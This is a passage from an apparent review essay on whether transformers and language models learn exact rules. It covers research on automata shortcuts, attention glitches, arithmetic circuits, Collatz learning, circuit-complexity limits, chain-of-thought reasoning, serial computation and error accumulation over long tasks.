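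Liu, Ash and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that a transformer can simulate an automaton with far fewer layers than there are input symbols. Each symbol can be represented as a small table that lists the next state for every current state. Two neighboring tables combine into one that covers both symbols, and two of those combine into one that covers four, so seven rounds are enough for 100 symbols. Some automata need even fewer layers. For parity, one layer can count the ones and look up whether the total is odd.

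The researchers trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to imitate 19 automata on random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. But the transformers' accuracy on parity fell when the test strings were longer than the training strings or had a different share of ones. A recurrent network stayed perfectly accurate on both tests.

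Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" for any solution with far fewer layers than steps, even an exact one. In practice, their networks seem to have only partly learned exact methods. A network that counts ones can fail on totals missing from its training data, as can the much larger models that Anil and colleagues tested. Random strings rarely have extreme totals. A million random 100-bit strings have only about a one-in-four chance of including one with 75 or more ones. A larger network can represent more totals, but it still needs examples to learn them.

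### Rare errors in a one-bit memory

The same five researchers later studied an even simpler task in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023). A network reads a list of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" stores the bit, "ignore" does nothing, and "read" requires the network to output the bit stored last. After "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the answer is 0. A two-layer transformer can represent the exact solution.

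The main network had six layers and 19 million parameters. It trained on sequences of 512 symbols in which about 80% of the instructions were "ignore". On new sequences of this kind, transformers could appear perfect. The researchers then tested sequences with 98% "ignore" instructions, where the last "write" is often far away, and sequences with only 10%, where the stored bit changes often. Both types are possible but extremely rare in the training distribution. The transformers made scattered errors on both, and the error rate varied widely between seeds. A one-layer recurrent network trained on a twentieth as much data made no errors in any of 100 runs.

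One possible cause is the way attention divides its weight among positions. Suppose the correct position has an attention score 6 points higher than every other position. Its share of the total weight among $T$ positions is

$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + T - 1}$$

The correct position receives 89% of the attention when there are 50 positions but only 45% when there are 500, so the other positions can outweigh the correct bit. Training the network to concentrate its attention reduced errors by about a factor of ten. Some errors remained because the network sometimes concentrated on the wrong "write".

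The researchers trained 10,625 transformers. More training data of the same kind, longer training and larger networks all helped, but far less than adding the rare kinds of sequence to the training data. With these added, 6 of 25 runs made no errors in testing. Each test covered more than 300,000 predictions, so by the rule of three the true error rate for such a run could still be about 1 in 100,000. These results show that a network can fail to learn a rule exactly even when the rule is trivial and the network is much larger than necessary.

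Ordinary addition uses the same memory, with the carry as the stored bit. A column whose digits sum to 9 acts like an "ignore" instruction because it leaves the carry unchanged, and any other column acts like a "write".

### An addition circuit that handles long carries

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* describes how small networks can learn to handle long carries. The networks sort each pair of digits into three groups: pairs that always produce a carry, pairs that never do, and pairs that sum to 9. They combine this information across columns before they write the first digit of the answer. In 555 + 448, the ones column produces a carry and the other two columns, which each sum to 9, pass it on, so the answer, 1,003, begins with a 1. The networks separately compute the last digit of each column's sum and then add any carry.

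This is much closer to the schoolbook rule than a procedure that looks back only a few columns is. It also fits the later networks' success with long carries.

Knowing the circuit could also make an exact test much easier. There are ten billion ordered pairs of numbers with up to five digits, but only $3^5 = 243$ ways to arrange the three groups across five columns. If researchers confirmed that a network sorts all 100 digit pairs correctly in every column and handles all 243 arrangements, they would have covered the carries in all ten billion sums. This works only if nothing else about the digits affects how the network handles carries, which researchers would also have to check.

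### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and their methods are harder to identify. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". Every number in these problems, including the answer, is a single token, so the model has to produce the whole answer in one forward pass. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where later layers compute the answer.

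Only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these later layers were needed for most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of these important neurons to simple patterns, which they call heuristics. For example, one neuron was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and another responded to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Each neuron slightly raised the scores of certain answers or passed on information for later layers to use.

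Several rough rules together can pick out an exact answer. Suppose one neuron favors results from 150 to 180, another favors results that end in 8, and a third favors results with a 5 in the tens place. Only 158, the answer to 226 − 68, fits all three. The model can get this answer without any single neuron doing the whole subtraction and without a table of stored answers.

Ablating the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy more on problems that fit its pattern than on others, which suggests that the model uses these neurons as described. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of suitable heuristics. However, the matching neurons together gave the correct answer slightly less support on the problems it got wrong.

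Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly process in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that these models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalized helix. It has nine components:

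$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for $a+b$, and layers 19 to 27 turn this into an answer. To test this account, the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of a number with the fitted helix. This preserved most of the information the model used for addition.

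Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use a version of the Clock method that Nanda and colleagues found. They could not identify the step that turns two helices into the helix for the sum, but they suspect it uses the same cosine identities. They also say Clock may be only one of several methods that a model combines.

The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to every fifth number is a heuristic in one description and part of a circle with period 5 in the other. They still differ on whether these parts form a coherent algorithm. Even if they do, the models do not carry it out exactly. On sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

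### The same task at different sizes

Nikankin and colleagues also compared two sizes of the same model family. The table shows accuracy on problems with numbers from 0 to 300 and answers that fit in one token.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |

The larger model has almost nine times as many parameters. It was much better at multiplication, no better at addition, and worse at division. Ablating the neurons that matched a problem lowered accuracy in both models, so both seem to rely on heuristics. The researchers suggest that the larger model has a more sophisticated set of heuristics.

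This is direct evidence that a large increase in size need not replace heuristics with a single rule. But it covers only one pair of models, and the researchers looked for patterns they had defined themselves, so they could have missed a more general procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark also warn that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms. Researchers have since applied such methods to commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Analyzing one model, however, cannot show how algorithms change with size.

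Nanda and colleagues varied the number of layers and the width of small networks trained on modular addition and found broadly similar circuits. Here too, size made little difference to the kind of solution, but this solution was general.

### Learning a rule one case at a time

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, studied a task in which the number of steps depends on the input. It comes from the Collatz sequence, a famous problem in number theory. Start with an odd number $n$ and replace it with $(3n+1)/2$ until the result is even, then halve it until the result is odd. For example, 7 becomes 11, 17 and 26, and halving 26 gives 13. If the first loop takes $k$ steps and the second takes $k'$, the result is

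$$\kappa(n) = \frac{(3/2)^k(n+1) - 1}{2^{k'}}$$

For 7, $k$ is 3 and $k'$ is 1. The last binary digits of $n$ determine both numbers, and $k$ is the number of ones at the end.

Fifty-six transformers of the same size were each trained on about 300 million examples, with starting numbers of up to a trillion. They differed only in the number base, which ranged from 2 to 57. Accuracy reached 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, but only 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3. It was generally higher in even bases, probably because a number's last digits in an even base reveal more about its binary form.

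Accuracy rose in steps, and the steps came at about the same levels in every base. Each time, the network learned inputs with a new combination of loop lengths. It was almost always right on the combinations it had learned and almost always wrong on the others. A combination makes up a share $2^{-(k+k')}$ of all odd numbers, which gives these levels:

| New combinations $(k, k')$ | Total share of inputs |
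|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 25% |
| (2, 1) | 37.5% |
| (1, 2), (3, 1) | 56.25% |
| (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) | 71.9% |

The errors were just as regular. In odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers were the correct answer multiplied by exactly 2, 4, 8 or another small power of two. The network had done the arithmetic correctly but stopped halving too soon, after the largest number of steps it had learned for that kind of input. Charton and Narayanan conclude that the difficulty is determining the length of the loops, since the networks handle the calculation well.

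The best networks had the same weakness. In the test, the base 24 network was never right when the first loop took 11 or more steps. Only about one odd number in a thousand has a loop that long, so this failure barely affects a score of 99.7%.

If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each combination, doubling the data would let it handle loops about one step longer and would roughly halve its error rate. As the data grew, accuracy would approach 100% without the network learning the general rule. This is only a rough model, because the frequency of examples is not the whole explanation. Training on more examples with a long first loop raised accuracy in base 24 to 100% after rounding, but lowered it to almost zero in nearly all odd bases. Adding rare cases worked well for the one-bit memory, but for this task, networks in odd bases seem to have needed to start with the common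 cases.

Charton and Narayanan believe that no network trained on finite data will handle every input. They point out that ordinary computer programs also have limits, such as the largest number they can store. But such a program follows the same rule for every number within its limit, whereas the Collatz networks failed on numbers well within their training range.

### Replacing shortcuts or adding to them

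These studies support two views of what scaling does. The first is that enough training replaces shortcuts with an algorithm. The best example is modular addition, where the network formed a general circuit and then lost its memorized answers. But the change came from longer training and weight decay, not from a larger network, and the complete task had fewer than 13,000 possible inputs. The small addition networks also learned a general way to handle carries, with the help of extra examples chosen for that purpose.

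The second view is that scaling adds more and better shortcuts. The comparison of the two Llama models supports this, as does the way the Collatz networks learned one combination after another. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B through much of its training and found that its heuristics built up gradually, with no sign that a different method came first or took over later. They suggest that improving models' arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture.

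The two views partly overlap. The modular addition circuit also adds up several signals, none of which would be reliable alone at limited precision. It counts as an algorithm because the signals combine to give the correct answer for every possible input. A collection of heuristics could in principle do the same for numbers up to 300, but it would need new parts for larger numbers, whereas a procedure based on digits can reuse the same parts.

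The Collatz task would be a good way to compare the views. Researchers could train networks of several sizes on the same data and record which loop lengths each one handles. If larger networks learn the rule, then beyond some size they should succeed on all loop lengths at once, including very rare ones. If they only collect more cases, each increase in size should add a few more lengths, and the networks should still make the same kind of error just beyond those lengths. Charton and Narayanan saw the second pattern during training, but they used only one size of network for all 56 bases.

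## Limits set by network depth, and the effect of writing out steps

The Collatz networks failed on long loops, but their scores do not show why. A network can fail to follow a rule for three reasons, which researchers call problems of expressivity, learnability and inductive bias. In an expressivity problem, no setting of the network's parameters gives the right answers. In a learnability problem, a good setting exists but training never finds it. Inductive bias is a learner's preference among the rules that fit its data, and it is a problem when training settles on parameters that work at familiar lengths but fail on longer inputs, even though better ones exist.

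If a network cannot express a rule, more data will not help it learn the rule. Extra parameters may not help when the network can already express the rule. BERT and the two-layer multiplication network could both express a solution, but ordinary training did not find one. Showing that a network cannot express a rule requires a proof, and the best-known proofs about transformers concern how many sequential steps a forward pass can carry out.

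### What a forward pass can compute

Each layer of a transformer processes every position of the text at the same time, so a calculation can use another position's result only if an earlier layer produced it. A network with 32 layers can therefore build on its own results about 32 times, whether the input has ten symbols or ten thousand. A longer input only adds calculations that run in parallel.

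Theorists make this precise with Boolean circuits, which consist of gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a rule for all lengths needs a family of circuits, one for each length.

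The class AC0 contains the tasks that such a circuit family can solve when its depth stays constant as inputs get longer and its number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. The class TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates let a circuit count, which AC0 circuits provably cannot do in general.

Addition is in AC0, even though a carry can travel a long way. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Let $g_i$ be true if the digits in column $i$ add up to ten or more, and let $p_i$ be true if they add up to exactly 9. A carry enters column $j$ if some column to its right starts one and every column in between passes it on:

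$$c_j = \bigvee_{i<j}\big(g_i \wedge p_{i+1} \wedge \cdots \wedge p_{j-1}\big)$$

A separate AND gate checks each pair of columns $i$ and $j$, with all the gates working at the same time, and one OR gate per column then combines the results. A 20-digit sum uses 210 of these AND gates and a 40-digit sum uses 820, but both require the same number of sequential steps. Multiplication is in TC0 and involves adding many partial products, which requires counting.

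Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain why a single pass cannot go beyond TC0. A small circuit can compute each part of a layer. Attention averages over all positions, so its circuit needs majority gates. The number of layers is fixed, so joining their circuits gives a circuit whose depth does not grow with the input. The proof assumes that the network's numbers have roughly $\log n$ bits of precision for an input of length $n$. With a constant number of bits, a transformer cannot spread its attention evenly over a long input, and its power drops to AC0.

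### Tasks outside TC0

Suppose five cups stand in a row and each input symbol is an instruction to rearrange them. The task is to say where every cup ends up. A finite automaton with 120 states, one for each order of the cups, can do this by following the instructions one by one. But nobody knows a method with a constant number of steps, and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) notes that theorists widely believe none exists. The task is among the hardest in the class NC1, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer can solve it in a single pass for inputs of every length.

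Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give two more examples: deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links, and solving systems of linear equations. Both lie outside TC0 under similar conjectures.

None of these conjectures has been proved. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, no one even knows whether TC0 contains every task that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input length. This could change soon. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, on November 23, 2026. But that result does not separate TC0 from NC1.

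If the conjectures are true, training data cannot remove the limit, because data only affect which parameters training finds. Greater width does not remove it either. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers whose width grows as a power of the input length can solve everything in TC0 but nothing outside it. An exponentially wide network could store a table of all the answers, but it would soon become too large to build as inputs got longer. Adding a fixed number of layers leaves the network within TC0.

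Making a network deeper as the input grows does ease the limit, and the depth may not have to grow fast. Liu, Ash and colleagues described a method for automata that combines neighboring instructions in pairs, so the number of rounds is only the logarithm of the input length. If each layer did one round, 32 layers would be enough for about four billion rearrangements of the cups. The theorem rules out a fixed-depth network that is right at every length, but for this task it hardly constrains the lengths anyone will test. The limit is more serious for tasks such as solving linear equations, for which nobody knows a general method whose depth grows so slowly.

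### Why parity is hard to learn

Transformers fail on parity for a different reason, since a TC0 circuit can tell whether the number of ones is odd. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate can check whether at least $t$ of the bits are ones. A string has exactly $t$ ones if it passes the check for $t$ and fails the check for $t+1$, and an OR gate over all odd values of $t$ gives the answer. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak set the parameters of a transformer by hand so that it computed parity, but could not reach such a solution by training.

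Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to how strongly the answer depends on single bits. They define the average sensitivity of a rule $f$ as the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings $x$ of length $n$:

$$as_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\#\{\,i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\,\}$$

Here $x^{\oplus i}$ is the string $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. For 100-bit strings, parity has an average sensitivity of 100, because flipping any bit changes the answer. The average sensitivity is about 8 for deciding whether ones are in the majority and 1 for reporting the first bit.

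Because attention averages over positions, flipping one of $n$ bits typically changes the result by only about $1/n$. To compute parity, the network has to magnify this difference enough to reverse the answer. It can do so with large parameters or with layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales the numbers at each position and magnifies their differences when they are close together. Either method also magnifies small errors in the parameters. If a network's estimate of the share of ones in a 100-bit string is off by 0.01, its count is off by one and its answer is wrong.

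To measure this fragility, Hahn and Rofin add a random change $\Delta$ of size $\rho$ to the parameters $\theta$ and compare the network's outputs $T$ before and after:

$$L_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\lVert\Delta\rVert=\rho}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\big)^2$$

The right answers are 1 and −1. For a network that computes the rule exactly, this quantity is provably at least about $as_n(f)/n$ as inputs become very long, however small $\rho$ is. For parity the bound is 1, the same value as for a network that always outputs 0. A solution for parity is therefore sharp and isolated, meaning that almost all nearby parameter settings fail on long strings. Training moves the parameters in small steps toward lower loss, which provides little guidance toward such a point. Even if training came very close, the resulting network would still fail on long enough inputs.

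Widening the network strengthens this guarantee of fragility, because the bound includes a correction that shrinks exponentially with width. However, the theorem covers only the limit of very long inputs, and it describes the solutions, not how training reaches them. In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, some runs learned parity, and the sharpness of their solutions rose steadily with length. Sharpness stayed orders of magnitude lower for less sensitive tasks. For parity at 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the loss dropped to zero.

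The same property gives networks an inductive bias toward less sensitive rules. Hahn and Rofin trained networks on 128, 256 or 512 examples of random rules for 10-bit strings. Across all 1,024 possible strings, the networks' answers followed a rule less sensitive than the true one. This bias helps when the true rule depends on few bits but hurts when every bit matters. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends the idea to rules that combine varying numbers of bits, arguing that the more bits a rule combines, the more sharply the function inside the network has to bend.

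### Seven theories compared with trained networks

Theories of what transformers can do often disagree, so Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven of them with experiments. They chose tasks from seven families:

- rules about a whole string of bits, such as majority and parity
- looking up symbols at stated positions
- rules that depend on two or three hidden positions
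- binary addition
- nested brackets, with and without a limit on depth
- chains of one to three lookups, each starting where the previous one ended
- questions about graphs, such as whether a path connects two points

The first experiment used transformers with four layers, trained on up to 65,536 examples and tested on new examples of the same length, which ranged from 8 to 256. A task counted as easy if at least one run, with any of five seeds and any amount of data, scored at least 90% at the greatest length. For most tasks, scores were adjusted so that guessing counted as 0%. The table shows how often each theory was right across 19 groups of tasks, or nine for the sensitivity theory, which covers fewer tasks.

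| Theory | What it assumes about transformers | Right when it predicted "hard" | Right when it predicted "easy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each attention head picks one earlier position | 9 of 11 | 6 of 8 |
| AC0 | Constant depth, no counting | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
| TC0 | Constant depth, with counting | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
| C-RASP | Attention can only count earlier symbols | 10 of 12 | 6 of 7 |
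| MPC | Positions exchange limited messages in rounds | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | Little information passes from earlier to later text | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 |
| Sensitivity | Rules that depend on every bit are hard to learn | 1 of 1 | 5 of 8 |

Together, the theories were right in 34 of the 40 cases where they predicted that a task would be hard, but in only 47 of the 83 where they predicted it would be easy. A prediction of ease usually means that some setting of the parameters could solve the task, or merely that the theory does not rule out a solution. Only the sensitivity theory concerns learning, so the others do not address whether training would find such a setting.

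A theory can also correctly predict that a task will be difficult, but for the wrong reason. On 8-bit parity with the largest training set, accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1% across the five seeds, where guessing gives 50%. Only 256 strings of 8 bits exist, so each appeared about 2,000 times in training, yet the networks did not memorize the answers. A lack of expressive power cannot explain this. Hahn and Rofin's networks learned parity on much longer strings, which suggests that the outcome also depends on the details of training. Similarly, every theory that covers finding paths in graphs predicted that the networks would fail, but they already failed on graphs with 8 points, and a limit on very large inputs does not explain failures on graphs that small.

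Adding data helped more with binary addition. The networks solved it only for short numbers, but on longer ones accuracy kept rising with the number of examples and varied widely between seeds. Altabaa and colleagues interpret this as a learning problem rather than a limit on what the network can express. On another task, deciding whether a given link appears in a list, the networks failed when the training data labeled only the final answer. They succeeded at nearly every size when the question came before the list and the data also labeled each link as a match or not. Bai and colleagues also used more detailed feedback, getting networks to learn multiplication by training on column totals.

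The networks in this experiment all had the same size and number of training steps, so it does not show what larger networks would learn. For tests on longer inputs, the researchers trained 27 configurations, combining three network sizes with nine position encodings. No encoding worked for every task. For brackets of one type with unlimited nesting, only one seed in one configuration succeeded up to the greatest length. That network was medium-sized, as was the only network that succeeded up to the greatest length on the link task with detailed feedback. When nesting was at most four levels deep, networks learned the brackets at every length they trained on, but did not generalize far beyond those lengths. Because they could find a solution for each training length, their failure on longer strings looks like a problem of inductive bias, the kind that the RASP-L conjecture tries to predict.

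The final experiment tested five language models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without letting them reason before answering. Each model received a description of the task, three solved examples and a test input of size 8 to 128. The models did well at all sizes only on tasks that involve spotting a single item, such as a 0 among ones or a link in a list. They failed on parity, addition and graph paths. They also failed on majority as the strings got longer, although the small networks had learned it at every length, so much larger models with far broader training were not always better at these rules.

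### How written steps lift the limit

Written steps lift the depth limit because each new token takes another forward pass, which can build on the earlier tokens. For parity, a model can go through the string one bit at a time and write down whether the count so far is odd:

$$t_i = x_i \oplus t_{i-1}, \qquad t_0 = 0$$

The operation $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the string 1011, the model writes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last bit is the answer.

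Since parity is already in TC0, writing out steps helps mainly by making the task easier to learn. Each written bit depends on only two others, so its sensitivity stays small however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin prove that the same holds for any finite automaton. When they trained a network to write these intermediate bits, its solution remained far from sharp even at lengths of around 300. But the network still has to find the right bit in strings longer than any it has seen, and the models that Anil and colleagues fine-tuned on written steps did badly on longer problems.

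For tasks outside TC0, written steps also add expressive power. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine by writing about $t$ tokens. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it writes on its tape and the direction in which it moves. The transformer never writes out the whole tape, so it has to work out which symbol is at the machine's current position. It adds up the earlier moves to find that position, uses attention to find the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol written then.

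They also prove a limit in the other direction, showing that roughly $t^2 + n^2$ steps are enough for a Turing machine to imitate a transformer that writes $t$ tokens on an input of length $n$. The table combines their results with later ones that Kolaitis and Sengupta report.

| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only tasks in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | Little or nothing more |
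| About $n$ | Every task that a finite automaton can, including the five cups |
| About $n^2$ | Whether a path connects two points in a graph |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the tasks that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

These results answer part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about size, because a transformer that writes out its steps can handle longer problems with the same parameters. However, the proofs show only that suitable parameters exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified normalization. Long chains also take a lot of computation, and a mistake in any step can make the final answer wrong.

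Altabaa and colleagues tested the practical effect by giving GPT-5 the same problems with reasoning turned on. It solved most of the tasks up to size 128, by their 90% standard, but still failed on nested brackets, binary addition and a task that asks whether the bits at three stated positions are all 1. The bracket failures probably come from the answer format, which required a list of every symbol that could legally follow each point in the string. In binary addition, 3% to 25% of the answers, depending on the format, ran out of space and were counted as wrong. Leaving out these answers raised accuracy considerably at some lengths, but didn't change which tasks met the standard.

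This is strong evidence that the model's failures without reasoning were not due to limits of its parameters, but weaker evidence that it learned exact rules. Each score comes from 128 problems, so even a perfect score would be consistent with an error rate of about 2%.

Looped transformers instead add steps by running the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, which increases depth without adding parameters. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), earlier work showed that a looped transformer can do any deterministic computation that written steps can, in the same number of rounds. When both are limited to about $\log n$ steps, the looped transformer can do strictly more. Each written step adds a single token, but each loop updates every position at once, so a looped transformer can combine instructions in pairs across the whole input.

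### The serial scaling hypothesis

Studies of scaling usually report compute as one number, whether the calculations run in parallel or in sequence. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that this distinction matters. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy Sudoku independently, but in a hard one each blank depends on others. Solving many easy puzzles may take as much total work as solving one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones. The hypothesis is that for many important problems, including reasoning and predicting physical systems, more parallel computation is not enough and progress requires more sequential steps.

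Their definition of a serial problem is stricter than being outside TC0. They call a problem parallel if circuits can solve it with a number of gates that grows as a power of the input length and a depth that grows only as a power of its logarithm, so the five cups count as a parallel problem. Evaluating an arbitrary Boolean circuit counts as serial if any polynomial-time problem does, which is widely believed but unproved.

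Another example is Rule 110, which updates a row of cells in rounds, with each cell either on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbors, so eight small rules describe the whole system. Yet finding a cell's state after many rounds seems to require working through most of them. A shallow network could avoid this only with exponentially more parameters, and it would need exponentially more data to train them.

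Liu, Preechakul and colleagues also cite experiments by others. On four sets of mathematics problems, longer chains of reasoning gave better results than using the same total number of tokens to generate several answers and taking the most common one. In a simulation where a network controls a humanoid body, a network with eight layers of width 256 did better than one with four layers of width 4,096, even though the wider network has roughly a hundred times as many parameters.

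This evidence is suggestive but does not establish the general claim. Taking a vote among attempts is a weak use of parallel computation, because no attempt can build on another. A deeper network may also be easier to train on a particular task for reasons unrelated to the number of steps the task requires. The argument that mathematics questions are serial rests on comparing them to circuits of unlimited size. A typical school problem takes only a few steps, which a network with dozens of layers might manage in one pass.

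The paper also acknowledges that its theory concerns the worst case, so a parallel method may still work on most inputs that occur in practice, and that such a method may give approximate answers that are good enough. These possibilities help someone who wants high average accuracy, but they don't help with exact learning. The hypothesis therefore matters more for exact rules than for most uses of these models.

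An advocate of scaling could accept the hypothesis and scale the number of steps as well, since Gwern's argument does not require the extra compute to be parallel. But a chain of a thousand dependent steps takes about a thousand times as long as one step, however many processors are available. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) supports the hypothesis and presents models that work through their input in sequence. It acknowledges that current hardware suits parallel work and that little can be done to shorten the running time as sequences grow.

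## Small error rates over long tasks

Writing out steps lets a model do calculations of any length, but each step is another chance to make a mistake. A model that gets 99% of single steps right will therefore fail most long tasks. Researchers disagree about whether such failures show that the model never learned the rule or that it learned it but sometimes misapplies it. They also disagree about how much scaling up models can reduce these failures.

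### The horizon formula

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$. Suppose also that $p$ stays the same throughout the task, that errors are independent of each other, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing $H$ steps without an error is then $p^H$. The horizon length is the number of steps at which this chance falls to a chosen success rate $s$:

$$p^H = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H \ln p = \ln s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

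*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and usually sets the success rate at 50%. The table shows the formula's results for three levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success | Chance of 1,000 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 90% |

When $p$ is close to 1, the 50% horizon is about $0.693/(1-p)$. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the horizon ten times as long.

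By this arithmetic, even a nearly perfect model would almost always fail at a long enough task. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error is less than 0.005%. The deep learning researcher Yann LeCun has used this kind of argument against language models that write one token at a time.

A small improvement in accuracy per step can also produce a large improvement on a long task. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it raises the chance of completing a 1,000-step task from nearly zero to more than a third. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore hide progress. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that the length of software tasks models could complete was doubling about every seven months. Under the formula, halving the error rate per step doubles that length, so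 each doubling requires a smaller gain in single-step accuracy than the last.

Neither reading is directly relevant to exact learning, which requires $p = 1$ on every valid input. If the error rate fell as a power of compute, the horizon would grow without limit as the same power, but it would still be finite for any finite amount of compute. A 50% horizon is also a low standard for an exact rule. A model with 99.99% accuracy per step can run for only about 100 steps before its chance of having made no errors falls below 99%.

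### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues measured how long a model can carry out a plan it has been given. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running sum. If the first three words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the correct sums are 88, 57 and −7.

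The experiments covered four sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three sizes of Gemma3, from 4 to 27 billion. In the main experiment, the models had to answer without writing out their steps. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns.

Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, and the gains showed no clear sign of shrinking, although four sizes are too few to establish a scaling law. The task needs no outside knowledge and every step is easy, so the extra parameters must have improved reliability without adding knowledge or the ability to do harder steps. The researchers suggest that larger models may contain redundant circuits whose errors partly cancel.

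The results also show that the formula's assumptions are wrong for these models. A constant accuracy of 99% would give a horizon of 69 turns, and a horizon of 15 corresponds to a constant accuracy of only about 95.5%. The models started well above 95.5% and became less accurate over the course of the task. They were nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. They had difficulty when they had to do both while keeping track of the sum.

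Accuracy may fall over a long task because the text grows longer or because the model's own mistakes lead to more mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if the model correctly added the new number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that an earlier mistake was not counted again.

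With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, but larger models lost less, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. With more errors in the history, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to produce a likely continuation of its text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

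Training models to reason before they answer eliminated self-conditioning, which increasing model size had not done. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every earlier answer was right. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely text, or because these models drop their old reasoning from the conversation and approach each turn afresh. Prompting Gemma3 models to write out steps did not eliminate self-conditioning.

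### How far reasoning extends the horizon

In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave the models all the words in a single turn and searched for the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3 (about 670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) could add up no more than six words. Models that reasoned in writing did far better. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the horizon formula to their scores.

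| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 |
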